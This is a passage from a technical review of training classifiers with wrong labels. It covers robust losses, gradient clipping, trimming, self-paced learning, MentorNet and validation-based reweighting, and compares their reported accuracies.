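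With q = 0.7 and 40% random errors, GCE raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. MAE reached only 67.0% and 9.0%. When 40% of labels were instead swapped between similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs, GCE did worse on CIFAR-10 than plain cross-entropy (76.7% against 80.1%). Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the networks gave some of these wrong labels high probabilities, in which case a weight based on p can't help.

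Those results come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Another experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors used a smaller network without data augmentation and measured accuracy after the last of 100 epochs. GCE scored 64.8%, barely above the 62.4% for cross-entropy, because the network had overfitted the wrong labels by then.

A truncated version, which is loss clipping applied to GCE, reached 79.1% in the same experiment. Its loss is constant whenever p is at or below a cut-off, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. The starting point matters, as it did with the six readings, because an untrained ten-class network gives almost every label a probability below 0.5. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they therefore trained on all the data for 40 epochs before applying the cut-off. The truncated version is similar to the trimming methods in the next section.

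Researchers have since looked for better compromises. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews losses that mix cross-entropy with a robust loss to avoid underfitting, and others that become symmetric when divided by their sum over all labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making losses symmetric. Applied to GCE, it produces a family of losses that runs from MAE to a linear loss called the unhinged loss.

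### Why capping the gradient does not stop wrong labels

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that gradient clipping, although already standard, does not in general protect against label errors. In a linear model with two classes that trains on one example at a time, clipping amounts to linearising the loss as a function of the score, as Huber's loss does for the error. Cross-entropy is already almost linear when the score strongly contradicts the label, because its gradient with respect to the score never exceeds 1. Even when the model is almost certain that a label is wrong, the example keeps a gradient close to that maximum.

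Their alternative is to linearise cross-entropy as a function of the probability. For a threshold τ > 1, the loss is

−ln p if p > 1/τ, and 1 + ln τ − τp otherwise.

This caps the factor 1/p at τ and the loss at 1 + ln τ, which is 3.3 for τ = 10. When p is small, the gradient with respect to the score is about τp, so it approaches zero as the model's probability for the given label does. Menon and colleagues prove that under random label errors, the best model for clean data has an expected loss on the noisy data within a fixed amount of the lowest possible. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) instead caps the length of the score vector, which keeps p away from zero and so bounds cross-entropy.

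One of Menon and colleagues' experiments shows the difference between the two ways of linearising. The data are 10,000 ordinary examples, centred at 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus 50 outliers near 200 and −200 with the opposite labels. The model is a single number θ, which multiplies the input to give the score. At θ = 0, the size of each example's gradient is half that of its input, so 50 outliers centred at a distance of 200 from zero cancel 10,000 examples centred at a distance of 1. Cross-entropy therefore has its minimum at θ = 0, where the model gives both classes equal probability for every input. Linearising in the score gives the same result, while linearising in the probability leaves the minimum almost where it was without the outliers.

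Clipping each example's full gradient at 1 would have helped in this case, because it would have cut the outliers' combined contribution from 5,000 to 50. It does not help when the inputs are small and only the labels are wrong. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, constructed such a case with four examples, all correctly labelled positive:

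- One at (1, 0).
- One at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number.
- Two at (γ, −γ).

A linear classifier predicts positive when θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is above zero, so θ = (1, 0) gets all four examples right. Suppose each label flips with probability η. A loss is convex if its slope never decreases as the score rises. Long and Servedio prove that for any η between 0 and ½, and any loss in a broad convex class, there is a γ for which the minimiser gets both examples at (γ, −γ) wrong, an error rate of 50%. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

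With cross-entropy, 20% flipped labels and γ = 1/24, for example, the minimum is near θ = (1.6, 3.2), which gives the two examples at (γ, −γ) a score of about −0.07. A large θ₁ would classify everything correctly, but the flipped copies of (1, 0) would then have very large losses, so θ₁ stays small at the minimum. The example at (γ, 5γ) has more effect on θ₂ than the two at (γ, −γ) together, and θ₂ rises until the scores of those two turn negative. Linearising a convex loss in the score leaves it convex, so Menon and colleagues can apply the theorem to clipping, but linearising it in the probability makes it non-convex.

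The theorem describes a worst case, and its scope is disputed. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes several later papers that treat the theorem as evidence against convex losses in general. But Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear model, not to the loss or the algorithm. If they are right, the theorem is not a strong argument against cross-entropy in neural networks, which are not linear. Menon and colleagues themselves expect practical data and non-linear models to suffer less than the worst case.

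Tolerance to noise does not guarantee accuracy either. The unhinged loss is 1 − z, where z is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). It is convex but falls outside the theorem because it can be negative. Its minimiser points in the direction of the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Random label flips shorten that average without changing its direction, so they make the classifier no worse. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) give a data set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly but on which this average gets half the examples wrong, even without any label errors.

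### How much the robust losses help in practice

Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy, in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated Menon and colleagues' experiments independently. Their test accuracies on CIFAR-100 with random label errors, in per cent, were:

| Loss | No errors | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.4 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy, batch clipping at 0.1 | 23.5 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
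| 1 − p (half of MAE) | 13.7 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| Partly linearised cross-entropy, τ = 10 | 60.6 | 54.8 | 43.1 | 24.3 |
| Partly linearised cross-entropy, τ = 50 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 49.1 | 26.9 |
| Partly linearised GCE, τ = 10 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 60.2 | 42.2 |

Batch clipping at 0.1 was so tight that the network learned little even from clean labels, so these results can't be used to judge the more usual threshold of 1. Partly linearised cross-entropy was worse than plain cross-entropy at τ = 10 and at least as good at τ = 50. Mizrahi and colleagues attribute this to a low τ making the loss too similar to 1 − p, which fails to train on 100 classes. A weak gradient at the start can't be the whole reason, because GCE has an even smaller gradient at p = 0.01 and it trained well.

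The baseline matters as much as the choice of loss. On MNIST with 60% random errors, plain cross-entropy scored 58.9% in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, 91.1% in Menon and colleagues' and 98.0% in the reproduction, where it matched the robust losses. The networks and training schedules differed. A large gain over a weak baseline is poor evidence for a robust loss. On this evidence, GCE with q = 0.7 is a sensible first choice for a classifier whose label errors are mostly random. It lowered accuracy by about two points on clean CIFAR-100 data and raised it by about 14 at both 40% and 60% errors.

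### Batch clipping in language-model pretraining

Large language models are usually trained with batch clipping, which doesn't always keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained each configuration with 20 random seeds, clipping the batch gradient at 1.0 throughout. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run diverged on clean text at any model size, but with 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs.

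That is 3 of 20 runs, compared with none on clean text. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The wider pattern is much stronger evidence. A model with 540 million parameters diverged in none of its runs at 30% noise and in all of them at 70%. Adding layers made divergence much more likely, while widening them had little effect. Since every run used clipping, the study does not show whether clipping prevented further divergences.

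Training was most likely to diverge when the inserted tokens came from a set of only five, and less likely as the set grew. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why an earlier study, which drew its noise from the whole vocabulary, saw no divergence. They also put noise into every document, so nearly all batches must have contained a similar share of it. Few batches would then have had unusual gradients, which is probably why capping the batch gradient was not enough.

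They use the attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much one token draws on another, to tell this failure from a learning rate that is too high. In their set-up, noise caused divergence in configurations where the largest logit at step 1,000 was above about 1,800, whereas the threshold for high learning rates was about 4,000. Normalising the vectors that produce these scores, a technique called QK-layernorm, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. But cleaning the data worked best, because noise raised the loss on clean text even in stable runs.

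### Thresholds that change during training

A fixed threshold becomes looser as training proceeds, because gradients tend to shrink. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a threshold of 1.0, which clips a gradient of 1.2 when batch gradients average 0.8. Later, when they average 0.2, the same threshold does not clip a gradient of 0.9, although that gradient is far more unusual.

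ZClip keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient's length and measures how many standard deviations z each new gradient lies above the mean. If z exceeds 2.5, ZClip shrinks the gradient to length μ + (2.5²/z)σ. For instance, if μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, a gradient of length 0.9 has z = 7 and shrinks to about 0.29. More extreme gradients end up closer to the mean. In a model with one billion parameters and a deliberately high learning rate, training diverged both without clipping and with a fixed threshold of 1.0, but remained stable with ZClip.

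In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set a separate threshold for each block of parameters, based on a running average of its past clipped gradients. They report that jumps in the loss usually have several causes, including outliers in the data, hardware faults, low numerical precision and training settings. Kumar and colleagues cite a 540-billion-parameter run with more than 20 such jumps, in which replaying the batch before a jump did not reliably reproduce it. A jump is therefore weak evidence that a particular batch contains bad examples. Both methods act on the average over a batch, so they can catch an unusual batch but can't reduce the influence of wrong examples spread evenly across batches.

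For wrong labels, the cap has to apply to single examples. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the cap on 1/p at every training step. The method fits two normal distributions to the cross-entropy losses and treats the one with the higher mean as the mislabelled examples. It then sets the cap so that the mislabelled group's average clipped gradient is at most a preset multiple of the clean group's.

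On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy across five kinds of label error from 60.4% with a fixed threshold to 74.0%. The gain was less than a point with 50% random errors (85.2% against 84.6%), but 34 points when the errors depended on the image (78.3% against 44.2%). On real annotation errors, a simpler threshold based on a running average did slightly better (82.2% against 81.5%). The method depends on the small-loss assumption at every step. Where rare correct examples have the largest losses, as in the skin-lesion data, it would probably treat them as mislabelled and set the threshold accordingly.

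## Leaving out or postponing high-loss examples

Clipping needs a threshold on the loss, and the right value changes as training brings the losses down. Trimming instead leaves out a chosen fraction of the examples, so someone who believes that about 20% are wrong leaves out the 20% with the largest losses, however large those are. Self-paced learning also uses a threshold on the loss but raises it during training, so examples left out at first can be included later.

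### Fit, discard, refit

Let α be the fraction of examples to keep. The trimmed-loss estimate comes from choosing the parameters θ and a set S of αn examples (rounded down) together, so as to minimise

the sum of ℓᵢ(θ) over all i in S.

For any given θ, the best S consists of the αn examples with the smallest losses. Finding the best θ and S together is much harder. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 examples out of 100. Sorting gives a shortcut when the model is a single number, but exact minimisation is intractable in general, even for linear regression.

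Shen and Sanghavi therefore alternate between the two choices, a procedure they call iterative trimmed loss minimisation:

1. Fit the model to all the examples.
2. Compute every example's loss under the current model and keep the αn smallest.
3. Refit the model to the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Discarded examples get a new loss in every round, so they can return to the training set. If each refit is exact, the trimmed loss never rises from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a set of examples that isn't the best one.

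With the six readings (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10) and α = 5/6, trimming needs only one round if it starts from the fit to all six, which is 2.5. The reading at 10 has the largest loss at that fit, so trimming drops it, and the other five average 1.0. Trimming also recovers from a start at 10, where loss clipping got stuck. It has to keep five readings, so the first round averages the outlier with the four nearest good readings and gives 2.84. The outlier has the largest loss at 2.84, so the next round drops it and gives 1.0.

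### What the proofs cover

In linear regression, the exact trimmed-loss estimate can reach a breakdown point of ½ in large samples, the highest possible, but only if it keeps about half of the examples. With α = 0.9, the breakdown point is about 10%, because if more of the examples were bad, some of the bad ones would have to be kept. The exact estimate is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true parameters as the sample grows.

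Shen and Sanghavi's guarantees for the iterative version apply to generalised linear models, in which the output is a fixed function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Only the outputs may be contaminated. For the linear case, suppose that α is below the fraction of clean examples, that this fraction is itself high enough, and that n is at least of order d log d for d parameters. If θ* is the true parameter vector and θₜ the estimate after t rounds, then with high probability

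‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ κ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + a term proportional to σ,

where σ measures the ordinary noise in the outputs. The factor κ is at most ½ even if the wrong outputs are arbitrary. Without noise, ten rounds would thus reduce the error about a thousandfold. If the wrong outputs are random, κ shrinks as the estimate improves, and convergence is faster still.

The noise term does not vanish as the sample grows, so the iterative estimate can be inconsistent. Ordinary noise determines how far a correct output typically lies from the prediction. Some random wrong outputs also fall within that distance, and their share stays about the same as the sample grows. In simulations with 100 parameters and σ = 1, the estimate's error stopped falling as the sample grew, while the error of a fit to the clean examples alone kept falling. With σ = 0.1, the two errors differed little for samples below 25,000.

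Trimming also needs a good starting point when the errors are systematic. If the wrong outputs follow a second linear model, the proof shows only that trimming converges to a model that the first fit is already close to. If the first fit is closer to the wrong model, trimming may well discard the correct examples.

### How much accuracy trimming recovers

Shen and Sanghavi's main test used CIFAR-10 with planted label errors. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

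| Type of error | Wrong labels | Trained on everything | Trimming | Trained on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Random | 30% | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Random | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| Random | 70% | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |
| Systematic | 10% | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Systematic | 20% | 80.2 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Systematic | 30% | 73.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
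| Systematic | 40% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

At 30% wrong labels, trimming recovered about 85% of the lost accuracy for random errors and 79% for systematic ones. This large gain required no verified labels. But Shen and Sanghavi knew the true error rate because they had planted the errors, and they set α five percentage points below the clean fraction. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. They ran four short rounds, stopped early to limit memorisation, and then four full rounds, each from fresh random parameters.

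Trimming helped less when ordinary training already worked well. On a 5% sample of MNIST with 30% random errors, trimming reached 91.1% accuracy and ordinary training reached 91.2%. With 40% systematic errors on the same data, trimming raised accuracy from 66.7% to 85.0%.

### Trimming within batches

If every loss is recomputed before each epoch, each example passes through the network at least twice per epoch. A common shortcut is to drop a fixed fraction of each batch, using losses that training computes anyway. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticises this shortcut for assuming the same error rate in every batch. At 20% contamination, a batch of 128 contains 26 bad examples on average, but the number normally varies from 17 to 35. Dropping exactly 26 would leave up to nine bad examples in some batches and remove at least nine good ones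 from others. The paper instead sets one threshold per epoch for the whole data set and applies it within each batch. It also replaces cross-entropy with a bounded measure of how much the prediction and label disagree.

*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses training that takes one example at a time from those that pass a loss filter. When the example is a good one, the expected squared distance to the solution shrinks by the factor

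1 − ημ(2 − ηL),

where η is the step size, L limits how fast the gradients of good examples can change, and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss over any sufficiently large set of good examples. The best step size is 1/L, which gives 1 − μ/L. The curvature μ can be much smaller for a subset than for all the good data, so a filter that rejects many good examples can slow learning even if it lets no bad ones through. The result assumes that a single solution fits all the good examples perfectly, which noisy measurements rarely allow.

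### Self-paced learning

*Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) introduced self-paced learning to avoid poor local optima, not to protect against outliers. The models it addressed had hidden variables, such as the position of an animal in a photograph labelled only with its species. Curriculum learning, an earlier approach, presents easy examples before hard ones but needs someone to rank them. Self-paced learning ranks them by their current losses instead.

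Each example has a weight vᵢ of 0 or 1. Apart from the usual penalty on large parameters, the method minimises

the sum over all i of [vᵢℓᵢ(θ) − λvᵢ]

over the parameters and the weights together. Including example i adds ℓᵢ − λ to the total, so for a given θ the best choice is vᵢ = 1 if ℓᵢ ≤ λ and vᵢ = 0 otherwise. (At exactly λ, either value is equally good.) For given weights, the best θ is an ordinary fit to the selected examples. Training alternates between the two, much as trimming does, but the number of selected examples can change from round to round.

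Kumar and colleagues began with two rounds of ordinary training on all the data. They chose the first λ so that it included more than half of the examples, then multiplied it by 1.3 after every round until it included all of them. The last stage is therefore ordinary training, and self-paced learning only provides a better starting point for it. In a task of finding patterns in DNA sequences, ordinary training ended in a solution no better than guessing in 18 of 100 runs, compared with one for self-paced learning. When each method used the best of its four random starts, self-paced learning reduced average test error from 35.4% to 30.8% for one of the five proteins and changed it by 0.6 percentage points or less for the other four.

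For the six readings, the result depends on the threshold λ and the starting estimate. Starting from θ = 2.5 with λ = 1, the first pass selects only the readings at 1.1 and 1.2, whose losses are 0.98 and 0.845, and averages them to get 1.15. All five good readings then have losses below 0.07, so the second pass selects them and gives 1.0. With λ = 0.5 and the same start, the first pass selects nothing, because even the nearest reading has a loss of 0.845. Starting from θ = 10, either threshold selects only the outlier, and the estimate stays at 10.

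As λ rises, it eventually exceeds the outlier's loss, which is 40.5 at θ = 1.0. If λ starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.3 each time, it reaches 39.4 after 14 increases and 51.2 after 15. The fit then includes the outlier, and the estimate goes back to 2.5, the plain average. Lowering λ to 39.4 again would not exclude the outlier, because its loss at θ = 2.5 is only 28.1.

On contaminated data, λ therefore has to stop rising before the bad examples enter training. *Step-E* (2025) raises the same objection to the classic schedule and reverses it. It identifies examples that remain outliers over time and drops them permanently, up to a preset fraction of the data. This prevents bad examples from returning, but a correct example dropped by mistake cannot return either, whereas trimming reconsiders every example in each round.

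### The robust loss behind the weights

With λ fixed, self-paced learning has the same objective as loss clipping. Substituting the best weight into vᵢℓᵢ − λvᵢ gives ℓᵢ − λ when ℓᵢ is below λ and 0 when it is above. In both cases this equals min(ℓᵢ, λ) − λ. Since the last term is constant, minimising the joint objective is the same as minimising

min(ℓ₁, λ) + min(ℓ₂, λ) + … + min(ℓₙ, λ).

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, prove a more general version that includes weights between 0 and 1. Let v(ℓ) be the weight of an example with loss ℓ, and suppose that it never increases as ℓ grows. They define a new loss as the area under the weight function,

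F(ℓ) = the integral of v from 0 to ℓ.

The slope of F at any loss ℓ is the weight v(ℓ). For the 0-or-1 rule, the slope is 1 up to λ and 0 beyond it, so F(ℓ) = min(ℓ, λ). If the weight falls linearly as 1 − ℓ/λ until it reaches 0, then F(ℓ) = ℓ − ℓ²/(2λ) up to λ and stays at λ/2 beyond it.

The proof relies on the fact that a curve whose slope never increases lies on or below each of its tangents. For an example whose current loss is ℓ₀, this means

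F(ℓ) ≤ F(ℓ₀) + v(ℓ₀)(ℓ − ℓ₀).

Once the weights are set, v(ℓ₀) is a fixed number, so minimising the sum of the right-hand sides over θ is a weighted fit. The two sides are equal at the current parameters, so a fit that lowers the right-hand total lowers the sum of F by at least as much. In the running example with λ = 1, the sum of min(ℓᵢ, 1) falls from 5.825 at θ = 2.5 to 1.106 at 1.15 and 1.050 at 1.0.

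The equivalence with loss clipping explains why self-paced learning is robust to outliers but can get stuck at the start of training. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) derives the same equivalence from a duality between the penalty on the weights and the robust loss.

Even if the objective keeps falling, the parameters may not settle anywhere sensible. Ma, Liu and Meng (2017) prove in *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* that, under mild conditions, any point the parameters settle at is a critical point of the robust objective, where its slope is zero. Their theorem requires a continuous weight function, so it does not cover the original rule, whose weights jump from 1 to 0. That rule still settles if every refit is exact and there are no ties, because it has only finitely many sets of examples to choose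 from. Neither argument guarantees that the result is the best solution.

Fan, He and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Paced Learning* that a low fixed threshold λ also discards correct examples that the model could learn later, which is a reason to raise λ during training even if a fixed value already gives a robust loss. They tested this on matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. On synthetic data, gradually raising λ worked better than every fixed value they tried. In another comparison, gradual weights gave errors of 0.060 to 0.065, against 0.095 for the 0-or-1 rule.

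Results were less favourable on real data with many wrong labels. Meng and colleagues trained detectors for 239 concepts on 91,223 YouTube videos, labelling a video as positive if the concept's name appeared in its title or other text. They stopped raising λ after about 100 rounds. Plain self-paced learning was slightly better than ordinary training on the top five results per concept (precision of 0.793 against 0.782) but worse over the whole ranking (mean average precision of 0.414 against 0.469). This may be because it learned the typical videos well but the less typical ones poorly.

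Meng and colleagues raised mean average precision to 0.533 by adding information from outside the loss. They grouped the videos by topic and gave more weight to groups whose text was closer to the concept. Since the baseline and plain self-paced learning used the same features, most of the improvement probably came from the extra information about which labels to trust.

*Self-Paced Learning for Images of Antinuclear Antibodies* (2025) applies self-paced learning to medical images, where one case can have several images and several labels. It presents the method as a way to deal with class imbalance as well as wrong labels, and adds components designed for the task. The basic rule alone would be a poor choice for imbalanced data, because examples of rare classes tend to have large losses and would enter training last.

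### How the selection goes wrong

Each round uses the current model to choose the data for the next, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Refitting lowers the losses of the kept examples, including any wrong ones, relative to those of the discarded examples. For example, Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator to learn digits from a mixture of digit and clothing images. With 30% clothing, the share of digits among the images kept rose from 78% to 97% over five rounds. With 40% clothing, the selection in the fifth round discarded the digits and kept the clothing, even though digits were still the majority of the data.

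The method can recover from a poor first round. With 20% clothing, the first selection contained a smaller share of digits (77%) than the original data (80%), but by the fifth round the selection was all digits. Starting each refit from fresh parameters probably helps, because the new model hasn't already memorised the examples that the last one kept. Stopping the early rounds before the model memorises its examples helps for the same reason.

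The fraction to keep can be wrong in either direction. If 40% of the examples are bad and the rule keeps 70%, at least a seventh of those it keeps must be bad. If only 10% are bad and it keeps 75%, it loses at least a sixth of the good examples, and usually the hardest ones. Shen and Sanghavi tested values of α that were too low on the small MNIST sample:

| Wrong labels | Trained on everything | α 5 points too low | 10 points too low | 15 points too low |
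|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| 40%, systematic | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| 70%, random | 80.9 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 68.0 |

When 40% of the examples had errors, trimming still did far better than ordinary training even with a large mistake in α. At 10%, there was little to gain, and dropping ten percentage points too many made the result worse. At 70%, only 30% of the examples are clean, so dropping 15 percentage points too many discards extra examples equal in number to half the clean ones. Trimming's lowest score in the table comes from that setting.

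Trimming can remove rare classes entirely even if α is exactly right, much as Co-teaching lost two minority classes in the skin-lesion data described earlier. Once trimming discards a whole class, the next model never trains on it, so the class's losses stay large. Trimming the same fraction from each class keeps every class in training, but it assumes that all classes have similar error rates. A class with many more wrong labels than the rest needs its own fraction.

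### A threshold that follows the losses

Trimming and gradual weights can be combined. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, do this with a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they call the adaptive alternation algorithm. It starts from a robust loss with an adjustable threshold c, and the slope of that loss gives each example's weight, as in Meng and colleagues' analysis. Training alternates between updating the model on the weighted losses and recomputing the weights. Every few iterations, the method resets c so that

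the average weight = α,

where α is now the expected fraction of good examples. The average covers losses from many earlier batches, so it depends little on the make-up of any one batch.

With the truncated loss min(ℓ, c), every weight is 0 or 1, so the rule sets c to keep a fraction α of the examples, which is iterative trimming. With the smoother Geman-McClure loss, the weight is 1/(1 + ℓ/c)². For the six readings with α = 5/6 and a starting estimate of 2.5, the first reset sets c to about 35 and gives the outlier a weight of 0.31. As the estimate improves, that weight falls to about 0.02, and the estimate settles near 1.03. The smoother loss leaves a small bias that trimming avoids, but it never removes an example entirely, so a good example that starts with a large loss can still affect the fit.

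Talak and colleagues prove that the weighting enlarges the region in which training converges to nearly the solution it would reach without outliers. The proof limits only the outliers' weighted gradients, so the unweighted gradients can be larger. It makes no assumption about how the outliers are distributed, but Talak and colleagues report that they could not derive a maximum contamination rate. One of the proof's conditions suits smooth losses better than the truncated loss.

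Their experiments with linear regression show that outliers can harm training even if they cancel on average. The errors in the outputs had a mean of zero, and gradient descent on all 1,000 examples at once found the right solution. Ordinary training on one example at a time did not converge, because single outliers kept moving it away from that solution. The adaptive versions converged better, and they also outperformed ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with random label errors.

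Talak and colleagues tested the adaptive truncated loss on Nerfacto, a program that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can then show it from new angles. They added random noise to the camera rays of 80% of the training pixels. Ordinary training produced no recognisable picture, while the adaptive truncated loss gave good views of the scene. It was the best of the methods they compared, and it still worked when 90% of the pixels had noisy rays.

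This is consistent with the breakdown point's limit of one half, which applies to the worst possible contamination. Random errors share no pattern, whereas the uncorrupted 20% of pixels all show the same scene. If the corrupted pixels had all shown a different scene, they would have formed a consistent majority, and the rule would probably have kept them and discarded the rest.

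## Learning the weights: MentorNet and clean validation sets

Trimming, self-paced learning and the robust losses all fix in advance how an example's weight depends on its loss. If someone has checked a small part of the data by hand, training can also learn the weighting rule. One approach, MentorNet, trains a second network to recognise wrong labels from the examples' losses. Another gives more weight to training examples that help the model do well on a clean validation set, a small set of examples with verified labels.

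### How MentorNet computes a weight

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *MentorNet*, use two networks. The student is the classifier they want to train. The mentor is a small network that gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, based on four inputs:

- The example's current loss under the student.
- The difference between that loss and a moving average of a chosen percentile of the losses in recent batches.
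- The example's label in the data set.
- The percentage of training completed so far.

The moving average and the stage of training matter because a loss of 2 is normal in an untrained ten-class network but suspicious once most losses are below 0.1. The mentor can also use an example's losses from several epochs, though the CIFAR experiments used only the current loss.

Training then goes as follows:

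1. For the first 20% of training, the burn-in, each weight is 0 or 1 at random, so that the student learns common patterns before its losses affect the weights.
2. After that, the student computes the losses on each batch, the mentor converts them into weights, and the student takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.
3. At two points, after a change in the step size, Jiang and colleagues refit the mentor to the student's latest losses. Between these points the mentor stays fixed.
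4. When training ends, the student makes predictions without the mentor.

The predefined version (PD) of the mentor imitates a formula and needs no clean labels. The formula gives a weight of 1 to losses up to λ₁, and the weight then falls linearly to 0 at λ₁ + λ₂. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, losses of 0.5, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Setting λ₂ to 0 gives the all-or-nothing rule of self-paced learning.

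The data-driven version (DD) learns from 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the set, whose true labels are known. The mentor's target output is 1 if an image's label in the data set is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The mentor is then an ordinary classifier that estimates how likely a label is to be correct, and nobody has to choose λ₁ or λ₂.

Either version amounts to a robust loss, provided the weight falls as the loss rises. If the loss is also the mentor's only input, the result of Meng and colleagues from the previous section applies, and the robust loss is the area under the weight curve. For the formula above with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, it levels off at 2. A learned mentor need not meet the condition, but Jiang and colleagues plotted their best DD mentors and found that the weight generally did fall with the loss. The mentor from epoch 21 gave more weight to large losses than the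 one from epoch 76, which makes sense if many correct examples still had large losses at epoch 21.

### MentorNet's results

Jiang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR label, with a fixed probability, by one drawn at random from all the classes. They trained ResNet-101, an image network with 84 million parameters, and a much smaller Inception network with 1.7 million. Accuracy on clean images, in per cent, was:

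| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% noise, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, 80% noise, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10, 80% noise, small network | CIFAR-100, 80% noise, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69 | 18 | 42 | 8 |
| Tuned dropout | 63 | 35 | 44 | 16 |
| Focal loss | 65 | 28 | 40 | 9 |
| Self-paced learning | 85 | 28 | 33 | 13 |
| MentorNet PD | 77 | 33 | 44 | 14 |
| MentorNet DD | 89 | 49 | 46 | 35 |

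(Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which slows memorisation.)

The DD version came first in all four columns, but the comparison on CIFAR-10 is uneven because no other method had the 5,000 verified labels. The CIFAR-100 result is more impressive because the mentor was trained only on CIFAR-10 images, yet raised accuracy from 8% to 35% on a data set with different classes.

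Without clean labels, the case for a mentor is weak. Self-paced learning beat PD by eight points at 40% noise, although PD's formula includes self-paced learning as a special case. With the small network at 80% noise, self-paced learning scored 33% against 42% for ordinary training, and PD improved on ordinary training by only two points. The choice of network mattered more than most of the rules. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, ordinary training of the small network beat every method applied to ResNet-101 except DD, probably because a small network has less capacity to memorise.

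Gains were smaller on larger data sets. On ImageNet with 40% random labels, MentorNet reached 65.1% accuracy, against 61.2% for ordinary training and 62.8% with strong dropout. WebVision contains more than two million images collected by searching the web for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so its label errors occurred naturally. On a 50-category subset, MentorNet raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.8%, while self-paced learning scored 57.6%. On the full set, MentorNet reached 70.8%, against 66.6% for dropout, and Jiang and colleagues reported this as the best published result at the time.

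### Focal loss under label noise

Focal loss is the only method in the table that strengthens hard examples. Its weight is

(1 − e^(−ℓ))^γ = (1 − p)^γ,

where p is again the probability of the example's label and γ controls how strongly the rule favours large losses. In the earlier calculation with 40% random errors, correct labels had p = 0.6 and wrong ones p = 0.044. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.16 and 0.91, so the wrong labels make up 40% of the examples but receive about 79% of the total weight.

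The measured harm was smaller than this suggests. With ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, focal loss was less accurate than ordinary training at 20% noise (79% against 82%) and at 40% noise (65% against 69%), but more accurate at 80% noise (28% against 18%). With the small network it made little difference. One likely reason is that a large network memorises most of the wrong labels even under ordinary training, so focal loss can do less additional harm. With the large network at 20% and 40% noise, focal loss was still much less accurate than the methods that reduce the influence of large losses.

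### Weighting by agreement with clean data

A mentor network still weights examples mainly by their losses, which are similar for wrong examples and rare ones. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses the direction of the gradient instead. It gives an example weight if a gradient step on that example would also lower the loss on a clean validation set.

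Let gᵢ be the gradient of training example i and gᵥ the average gradient on the validation set. Imagine a trial step in which example i has a small weight εᵢ:

θ̂ = θ − α(ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₙgₙ).

By the chain rule, the validation loss changes at the rate −α(gᵥ·gᵢ) as εᵢ grows from zero. The dot product gᵥ·gᵢ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Ren and colleagues set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1:

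wᵢ = max(gᵥ·gᵢ, 0) / [max(gᵥ·g₁, 0) + … + max(gᵥ·gₙ, 0)].

The weights apply to one real step, and the next batch gets new ones.

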